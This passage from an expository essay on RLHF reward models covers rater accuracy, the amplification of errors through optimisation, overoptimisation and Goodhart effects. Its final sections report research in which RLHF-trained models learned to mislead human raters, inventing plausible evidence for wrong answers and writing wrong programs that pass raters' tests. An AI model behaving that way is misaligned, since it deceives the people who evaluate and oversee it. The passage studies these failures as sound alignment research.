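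In the experiment, the harmful answer won 13.4% of the time under this rule, compared with 25.1% under standard training, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The improvement came from the risk aversion, since the same distributional model without it did worse than the standard one. The mean-and-deviation version improved less, to 20.3%. The reward models were choosing between prepared answers. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores, and a chatbot might find other harmful answers during training.

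The method also measures the share of the variation in utility across a whole dataset that the answers themselves explain, and a low share is a warning sign. With the mean-and-deviation version, the share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. That low combined share could alert a developer that something was missing, even without labels showing which dataset each comparison came from.

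Risk aversion would also favour including the aid information, since the lowest utility is 0.9 if it is included and 0 if it is left out. These utilities are hard to learn, because an 80% vote for leaving the information out does not show how badly the other 20% need it.

### Scoring each criterion separately

If the criteria are known, raters can score each one separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used answers that raters had graded on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Raters had also compared the same answers in pairs, saying which they preferred and how strongly. The researchers fitted several reward models to these data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as better.

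| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Adjusting the last model further raised its accuracy to 94.1%. Scoring five criteria separately did not improve overall accuracy, although it did slightly better than scoring helpfulness alone on the hardest chat questions (85.5% against 84.2%). Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, and combining them worked best.

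Wang and colleagues combined the five scores into one number by trying weights from −1 to 1 for each criterion and keeping those that did best on RewardBench. The trade-off rates were explicit, but they were chosen to do well on the same benchmark used to test the model. Despite this advantage, the five-criteria model came second to helpfulness alone.

The researchers also removed much of the disagreement between raters when they prepared the data. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This makes the labels more reliable, but if two groups of users want different things, the pairs that would show the difference are the most likely to be dropped.

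Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found more benefit in separate criteria. They trained one network with two outputs, an overall score fitted to comparisons and a set of scores fitted to ratings on each criterion. With a small Gemma language model and 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0% for the overall score and from 55.8% to 65.4% for the average of the criteria scores. The data used to train each output also improved the features that the other output relied on.

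The criteria also made the overall score harder to exploit. In best-of-N selection with up to 405 answers per prompt, the answers chosen by the joint model kept improving, as scored by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse in this test than using the overall score alone, because the criteria model had too little good data. The larger reward model was also trained on preferences, so the test does not show whether the answers became more accurate.

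Zhang and colleagues still had to combine the criteria. In some tests they took a plain average, which counts a point of verbosity as much as a point of correctness. In others they trained a small network to set the weights, and a 7-billion-parameter model then scored 89.0%, against 88.8% for an earlier model ten times its size. But they fitted those weights to preference comparisons, so the trade-offs between criteria again came from raters' choices.

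### Choosing the trade-off

The best argument for a single number is that a policy must eventually give one answer to a prompt, and any consistent rule for picking that answer implies some trade-off between users and between criteria. Keeping separate scores only postpones that decision. In the results from Wang and colleagues, one well-chosen rating also predicted the better answer at least as well as five ratings did.

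This argument supports having a trade-off, but it does not support whichever one the data happen to produce. Reasonable rules can give different rankings. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every user with an answer worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Averaging users' utilities ranks the two answers equally, while multiplying them ranks the first higher. Choosing between such rules is an ethical decision, and anyone who uses Bradley-Terry training makes it by default.

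*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers select raters, write instructions and combine judgements in very different ways, often without explaining why. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which two of these choices, the demographic mix of raters and the way disagreement was handled, changed how the trained model behaved.

In the aid example, a developer could give low-income students' choices more weight. Including the information would win only if each of their choices counted more than four times as much as another user's. A weight of ten would be justified, since these students lose 1 when the information is missing and the others lose 0.1 when it is there. The developer can't tell from the comparisons alone who the students are or what they stand to lose, so they have to find out separately before setting the weight.

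## Preferred answers and true answers

In the worked example, 60% of raters preferred the short correct answer A to the false answer C, so A scored 0.41 higher. If 60% had preferred C, the reward model would have fitted their choices equally well and scored C higher. The general argument runs as follows:

1. A reward model's scores predict which answers raters choose.
2. A rater's choice depends on what the rater can see in the two answers and on what the rater values.
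3. For some questions, a true answer and a false one look alike to most raters, or the false one looks better.
4. The reward model can therefore score the false answer higher, even with unlimited comparisons.

A reward model's scores predict raters' choices because it is trained to predict them, using a loss that does not depend on whether an answer is true. The model might still learn to favour true answers. Developers build it from a language model, which may already have learned from its original training text which medical claims are true. If raters reject the errors they can spot, the reward model might learn to penalise false claims in general, including those that raters would miss. But it would then predict raters' choices badly on the claims they miss, so training on more comparisons of that kind would undo this.

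Raters' choices depend on both what they notice and what they value. A rater who notices a small error in an answer may still prefer that answer because it is clearer.

The importance of this argument depends on how true and false answers look to raters, which is an empirical question. If true answers usually look better, or if enough raters notice the errors in false ones, false answers will rarely get the higher score.

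### When votes track the truth

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to trust majorities. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above 50%, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows, but if it is below 50%, the chance falls towards zero.

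With three raters, the majority is right if at least two of them are. This has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is each rater's chance of being right. Larger panels widen the difference between good and bad raters:

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
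| 101 | 98% | 16% |

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) uses the three-person formula to explain a result from its own labelling studies. In the blocks of items where the target was rarest or most common, error rates rose as the researchers combined more judgements. The theorem predicts this when the average individual is usually wrong.

A reward model typically has only one label for each pair, but it learns from many similar pairs, so a large dataset acts much like a large jury on each kind of answer. If 45% of raters pick the true answer across many such pairs, the model learns to score the true answers about 0.20 lower than the false ones, since log(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20.

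The theorem also requires raters to make their errors independently. Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes if they have heard the same health myths or find the same confident tone convincing. Suppose 80% of claims are easy and 20% are misleading, and each rater is right 85% of the time on the easy claims and 35% on the misleading ones, which averages 75%. If raters were right 75% of the time on every claim, a majority of five would be right 90% of the time. With this mix, the majority is right only 83% of the time. With thousands of raters the figure falls to 80%, because the majority gets almost every easy claim right and almost every misleading one wrong.

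Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report similar figures from Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked 475 people to research 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and say whether each was accurate. Individual ratings agreed with labels from high-quality raters 75.1% of the time. Using the most common rating for each sentence, out of an average of 5.5, raised agreement only to 80.6%. The comparison with 90% is rough, because the number of ratings varied and the researchers counted ties as "inaccurate". Still, the small gain suggests that some sentences misled most of the people who checked them.

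### How many raters must notice an error

Suppose that a share d of raters spots the error in C and chooses A. The others miss it and choose C with probability s, perhaps because C sounds more confident. The share of raters who choose A is then

d + (1 − d) × (1 − s)

This is more than half only if

d > 1 − 1/(2s)

If s is 80%, more than 37.5% of raters must spot the error for the true answer to win:

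| Share who spot the error (s = 80%) | Share choosing the true answer | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | −0.58 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |

In this model, the 60% who preferred A in the worked example could be the 50% of raters who spotted the error plus a fifth of the 50% who missed it.

The threshold depends heavily on how attractive the false answer is. If raters who miss the error choose at random, s is 50% and the threshold is zero, so a few knowledgeable raters give the true answer a majority. At s = 60% the threshold is 17%. The threshold never exceeds 50%, because a majority who spot the error can outvote everyone else. If true answers tend to be better written, s is below 50%, and most votes go to them even if no rater checks the facts.

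The formula assumes that everyone who spots the error chooses the true answer. If one in ten of them still prefers C, for example because it is clearer, the threshold at s = 80% rises from 37.5% to about 43%. In terms of the attention formula, a higher d raises the attention multiplier, and s sets the default.

### Crowdworkers and factual errors in 2023

An early study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), measured how much raters penalise factual errors and how often they notice them. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some generated by four language models and the rest human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever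 criteria they thought important.

The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Six of the ten had some effect, and refusing to answer had the largest. Factual errors lowered the rating much less, as did inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the user's request). The four kinds with no measurable effect were the rarest.

These estimates rely on crowdworkers to find the errors. Crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that the same model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these texts. Hosking and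 colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences their judgement of specific errors.

In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, the researchers varied how assertive the writing was. Hidden instructions told the models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The researchers also annotated 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

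| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the writing became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The cautious texts probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

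If every error that the crowdworkers marked was real, they found about 57% of the errors in cautious texts, 21% in ordinary texts and 9% in assertive ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only a subset of the texts and knew what they were testing. In the first experiment, the researchers combined four annotations of each text by taking the most common one. If they did the same here, the percentages may understate how many individual crowdworkers noticed an error.

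If 21% of raters detect the error in a false answer, that answer wins a majority when more than 63% of the remaining raters prefer it. If only 9% detect the error, 55% is enough. Assertive writing could hide the error and also make raters prefer the false answer. Texts that people rated as more assertive tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since good answers may seem more assertive.

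### Raters' accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Studies since 2023 have tested whether people prefer the more accurate of two answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt and then planted errors in one of them. Three people compared each pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and chose the answer without planted errors in 76.8% of the rest, or about 63% of all comparisons. They chose the answer with planted errors in about 19% of all comparisons.

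The researchers added the errors without making the false answer's style more attractive. If raters who missed the errors chose at random, a success rate of 76.8% means about 54% of raters spotted them. When more than half of raters spot the errors, the true answer wins however attractive the false one is. But 54% is an average, and the share can be well below half for errors that are harder to spot.

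*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found a similar rate for answers from two versions of an AI assistant. Raters saw the relevant background material and could declare a tie, which they did in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they chose the more correct answer 41 times, or 72%. The sample is small, and a language model judged which answer was more correct.

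Both results are clearly above chance, so preferences carry information about truth. But an overall rate above 70% can include kinds of question on which most raters choose the false answer, so the jury theorem's caveat about averages still applies.

Citations can make an answer look more reliable than it is. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by language models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes.

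Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters favoured an answer almost as much for citing irrelevant pages as for citing pages that backed it up. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. But if voters had been opening the links, the difference between supporting and irrelevant citations would probably have been larger.

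Language models acting as raters can do worse than chance. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of programs for difficult coding problems, one a correct solution and the other a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program only 26 to 42% of the time. The researchers suggest that the judges may have favoured text like their own. By the jury theorem, adding independent judges with this bias would make the majority less accurate. Letting the system run the code raised its accuracy to about 71%.

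### Removing format bias from the reward model

If attractive formatting helps false answers outscore true ones, a reward model that ignores formatting should favour true answers more often. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested this idea in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They illustrate the problem with two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is longer, uses bold text and an exclamation mark, and attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". An existing reward model scored the false explanation slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

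The researchers looked for neurons in the reward model whose activity rose or fell with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the words of the prompt. They then fixed each of these neurons at its median activity, whatever the answer. The change affected fewer than 2% of the neurons and required no retraining. In the example, the correct explanation now scored 0.0625 higher than the false one.

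To test the effect on a policy, they applied the method to two reward models and used each model to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They trained two language models on these choices by direct preference optimisation and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Language model | Reward model | Score with original rewards | Score after removing format bias |
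|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | GRM | 58.50 | 59.50 |
| Llama 3 | FsfairX | 59.21 | 58.89 |
| Gemma 2 | GRM | 62.78 | 63.06 |
| Gemma 2 | FsfairX | 59.99 | 60.39 |

Truthfulness rose in three of the four settings, but by no more than one point, and the researchers report no margins of error for these scores. The two gains with GRM are the better evidence because the method reduced GRM's bias, lowering the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer from 54.9% to 51.7%. For FsfairX, that share stayed at about 63%, so less format bias is unlikely to explain that model's results.

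The detection threshold suggests why the gains might be small. Removing a preference for attractive formatting moves s towards 50%, which lets a few knowledgeable raters decide the outcome, but it does not raise d. Where no rater noticed the error, an unbiased reward model can at best score the two answers equally.

### Raters who check the facts

One objection is that the argument assumes careless raters. A developer can instead recruit experts, tell them to look things up and ask them to put accuracy first.

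Expertise seems to reduce the influence of surface features. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. Length had a Bradley-Terry coefficient of 0.141 in their votes, compared with 0.33 in Search Arena and 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation, while more varied sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, raters who had or were studying for PhDs penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

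In both datasets the raters could open the cited sources, but the analysis did not measure whether they did or whether the answers they chose were more accurate. A reader can also spot a mismatched reference list without checking any facts.

Instructions alone do not ensure that annotators catch factual errors. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers checking for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the factual errors. They earned 60 pence for checking two texts for seven kinds of error. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, that allows less than three minutes for both texts. The instructions did change what the checkers valued, since their overall quality ratings matched the errors they had found more closely than did the ratings of people who had not looked for errors.

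Practice and evidence help more. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with the same people, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of the gain could come from having seen particular sentences before. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker and tested ways of using it to help raters with 280 sentences on which it had low confidence. Showing raters its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the verdict was right but worse where it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. For the more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

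The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, more often than the human majority. Using its rating when it was confident and a human majority otherwise gave the best results, at 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters could see the quotations.

Raters who check facts therefore favour true answers more often, and developers can raise d well above the level that Hosking and colleagues found. But Jain and colleagues asked raters whether a sentence was accurate, not which of two answers people preferred. The more a developer trains, equips and instructs raters to judge accuracy, the more the labels become judgements of correctness rather than preferences.

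### Informed preferences

Another reply is that raters' mistaken choices don't reflect what they really want. Someone who asks whether antibiotics shorten a cold wants to get better, and would reject answer C if they learned it was false. On this view, the proper target is an informed preference, meaning what a person would choose if they knew all the relevant facts. A person with that knowledge would choose a true answer over a false one.

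*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes informed preferences as a partial solution. The idea accounts for preferences that change because a person learns something, and it could extend to what the person would want after thinking harder.

People who know the facts would often prefer the true answer, since a false medical claim is useless to a patient who knows that it is false. But they may prefer an untrue or doubtful answer when they want something besides accurate information. A person who knows that a legend about a local castle is untrue may still prefer the tour script that tells it as fact, and a grieving user may prefer a comforting statement that they would admit is doubtful. An informed rater may also accept a small error in an answer that is otherwise much better.

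Developers also have no direct record of informed preferences. To collect one, they would have to find out the relevant facts, such as whether antibiotics shorten a cold, and give them to raters before the raters compare answers. Once developers knew those facts, they could label the answers as correct or incorrect without asking for a preference.

Developers might instead try to infer informed preferences from ordinary choices, using a model of the mistakes people make. But Tan and colleagues recount a result showing that choices alone cannot separate a sensible account of human error from absurd ones that fit equally well, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to get what they least want. Favouring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. Developers need outside knowledge of where raters go wrong, which for factual questions includes knowing the right answers.

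Tan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target, and argue that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. In their view, raters in RLHF are usually judging how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting what they would like as users. A model can learn an approximation of that standard from their choices.

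If a developer treats raters' preference for answer C as evidence about truthfulness, it is weak evidence, and the developer can set it aside in favour of results from medical trials. There would be nothing to correct if the preference itself were the target.

The description fits some datasets better than others. For the final evaluations, InstructGPT's raters had instructions to prioritise truthfulness. By contrast, Hosking and colleagues asked their quality raters for a preference, namely how happy they would be with each answer. The proposal also leaves open who chooses the standards. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. That may be difficult for standards of harm or political balance, but once people agree that medical answers should be true, they do not need to negotiate the medical facts, such as what antibiotics do.

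### Questions that preference can settle

For matters of taste and tone, there may be no standard beyond people's reactions. If a user enjoys one poem more than another, no reference work can show that the user is mistaken. Jain and colleagues make the same point when they write that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI systems on human preferences. In the worked example, 55% of raters preferred B to A when both were correct, which gave the developer information about style that a medical reference could not provide.

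| Question | What settles it | What raters' choices provide |
|---|---|---|
| Which poem does this user enjoy more? | The user's own reaction | The answer, if the rater is the user |
| Does this reply sound too blunt? | How its readers would take it | A sample of reactions |
| Do antibiotics shorten a cold? | Medical evidence | Evidence that depends on what raters know |

Even on questions of taste, a contractor's favourite poem is only indirect evidence of what another reader would enjoy. Search Arena avoids this problem by letting people vote on answers to their own prompts. When three experts judged a sample of 100 of these votes, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. An expert and a user who disagree about a fact can't both be right, but if they disagree about style, both may be reporting their tastes correctly.

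Many questions combine fact and taste, and one score can still summarize the answers reasonably well if people are willing to trade one quality for another. Tan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks and give the example of weighing correctness against verbosity in mathematics homework. They doubt that a score learned in one context will carry over to others.

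## What training on the score does to errors that raters miss

A reward model that scores a false answer too highly does harm only when someone uses the score. Training applies the score to every answer the policy writes, so a small scoring error can greatly change which answers the policy gives.

### The tilted policy

If the policy can represent any distribution, the best one under optimisation pressure k gives each answer the probability

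starting probability × e^(k × score) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(k × score) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this "tilted" policy is best, use the formula to rewrite the objective (average score minus 1/k times the KL divergence from the starting model). For any policy at all, the objective equals

(1/k) × log Z − (1/k) × (KL divergence of that policy from the tilted policy)

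The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so only the tilted policy maximizes the objective.

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers to a question are convincing but wrong, and that they score 1 point higher than the correct ones. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the wrong answer. The odds of a wrong answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^k:

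| k | Odds multiplied by | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |

The effect of training on the share of wrong answers depends on k and the gap only through their product. If 55% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the gap is small, at 0.20, but k = 10 still raises the share of wrong answers to 45%.

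### Which traits become more common

The same reasoning works for any trait of an answer, such as being wrong, being long or agreeing with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for the change in how common a trait is:

share after training − share before = Cov(trait, e^(k × score)) / Z

A trait becomes more common under the tilted policy exactly when it covaries positively with e^(k × score) over the starting model's answers. The trait equals 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not. Its share under the tilted policy is the starting model's average of trait × e^(k × score), divided by Z, the starting model's average of e^(k × score). Subtracting the trait's share under the starting model leaves the covariance divided by Z, and Z is always positive.

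In the example with k = 2, if correct answers score 0, the weights e^(k × score) are 1 for correct answers and 7.39 for wrong ones, and Z is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.64. The covariance is 0.739 − 0.1 × 1.64 = 0.575, and dividing by Z gives 0.35. Adding this to the original 10% gives 45%, as in the table.

For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance equals p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it), where p is the trait's share before training. If p is close to zero, there is little to amplify. With the same gap and k = 2, a model that gives the wrong answer once in a thousand times before training gives it about seven times in a thousand afterward. Shapira and colleagues point out that this protects a starting model that gives the right answer with high probability.

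At low pressure, whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls depends on which group has the higher average score. At high pressure, a few very high scores can reverse the direction. Suppose all correct answers score 0, while 90% of the wrong answers score −1 and the other 10% score 3. Wrong answers then average −0.6, so a developer who compared averages would see no problem. With k = 0.3, the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 9.2%. With k = 2, it rises to 82%, because the few wrong answers that score 3 each receive a weight of 403.

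### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection can amplify errors without changing the model. If wrong answers always outscore correct ones, it selects a correct answer only when all N answers are correct. When 10% of the model's answers are wrong, best-of-4 selects a wrong one 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81% of the time.

Since only the order of the scores matters here, a lead of 0.01 for every wrong answer has the same effect as a lead of 10. Shapira and colleagues give the corresponding formula, in which U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer:

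share after selection − share before = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

In practice, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap. Suppose wrong answers make up 30% of the top-scoring tenth and 7.8% of the rest, which still gives 10% overall. Suppose also that they are spread evenly within each part. Best-of-16 picks from the top tenth 81% of the time, so it selects a wrong answer about 26% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the rate of wrong selections approaches 30%.

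### Overoptimisation

So far the scores have been fixed, with one known error. Real reward models also make mistakes that their raters would not, and these matter more as the policy moves away from the answers the raters compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and tracked the score from the 6-billion-parameter model.

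The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues called overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's score followed these curves, with constants α and γ fitted separately for each method:

- Best-of-N: d × (α − γ × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − γ × log d)

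The tilted policy may explain why the square root appears. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, tilting raises their average by k × s² and produces a KL divergence of k² × s² / 2. The gain is therefore s × √(2 × KL), so doubling it requires four times the KL divergence. The terms with γ describe what is lost as the reward model becomes less reliable. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve to values of N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

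Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same drift. In the reinforcement learning runs, penalising drift didn't improve the large model's score at any given drift. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to answers that have become far too long. Random error alone cannot explain the fall. If the small model's score is the true value plus independent bell-curve noise with the same variance as the true value, half of any gain in score is real, so true value rises more slowly than the score but never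 falls.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the large model's score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested each with best-of-N, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gain it reached according to the 70-billion-parameter model. That peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to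 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse for every model.

Their theory explains the slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 × log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Drift imposes another limit of √(2 × KL) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies, so a developer should let the permitted drift grow with log M. Drift beyond that cannot raise the limit set by the comparisons and risks overoptimisation. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with an approximation of the tilted policy.

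In both of these experiments, the large reward model defines what counts as a good answer. The experiments measure how far the small model departs from the large one, but they cannot detect errors that both models share. If the large model also preferred confident false claims, a policy that learned to make them would appear to improve on both models' scores. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. More comparisons, larger reward models and fresh labels during training can all bring the score closer to the raters' choices, but they do not correct it when the raters themselves prefer a false claim.

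### When a drift penalty fails

A drift penalty is meant to limit the damage from errors in the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Extreme errors are then rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

In the proof, a policy copies the starting model almost all the time but gives an answer scoring above some threshold t with probability 1/t. Each such answer adds more than t to the total, so the average score rises by about 1 or more whatever the threshold. The drift depends on how rare these answers were to begin with. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, in which the probability is e^(−t):

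| Threshold t | Policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 time in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score with almost no drift from that model by occasionally giving answers with extremely high scores. If those high scores come from error, the policy's answers are no better on average than the starting model's. When the tail is light, a small drift can raise the average score only slightly.

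Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the average true value without bound. This holds when an answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, both the true value and the error are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On text written by a chatbot, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of text. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above average but was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score.

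The reassuring result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of true value. Suppose the score is accurate for excellent and terrible answers but has large errors for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and selecting for still higher scores does not produce excellent answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. When raters miss a mistake, the error in the score inherently depends on the answer's true value, because the answer scores too high by being wrong in a way that looks right.

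### Approval and correctness in a human study

To test whether training exploits errors that people miss, researchers need human raters and a separate record of what is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had both for the two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

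The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with three rewards. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests. It also matched human verdicts almost as well as the verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

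The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs on 250 items per task, without knowing whether an output was produced before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
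|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it failed does not explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

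The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. Some of these programs passed every test a rater wrote but failed most of the full set. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort.

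As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness improved, and the rate of false approvals rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small and far weaker than those of 2026. Raters with more time would probably have caught more errors, though many real users spend less than three minutes on an answer. The programming result comes from a reward that copies the tests people tend to run, not from a reward model, and those tests are only part of how people judge code.

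### A failed replication

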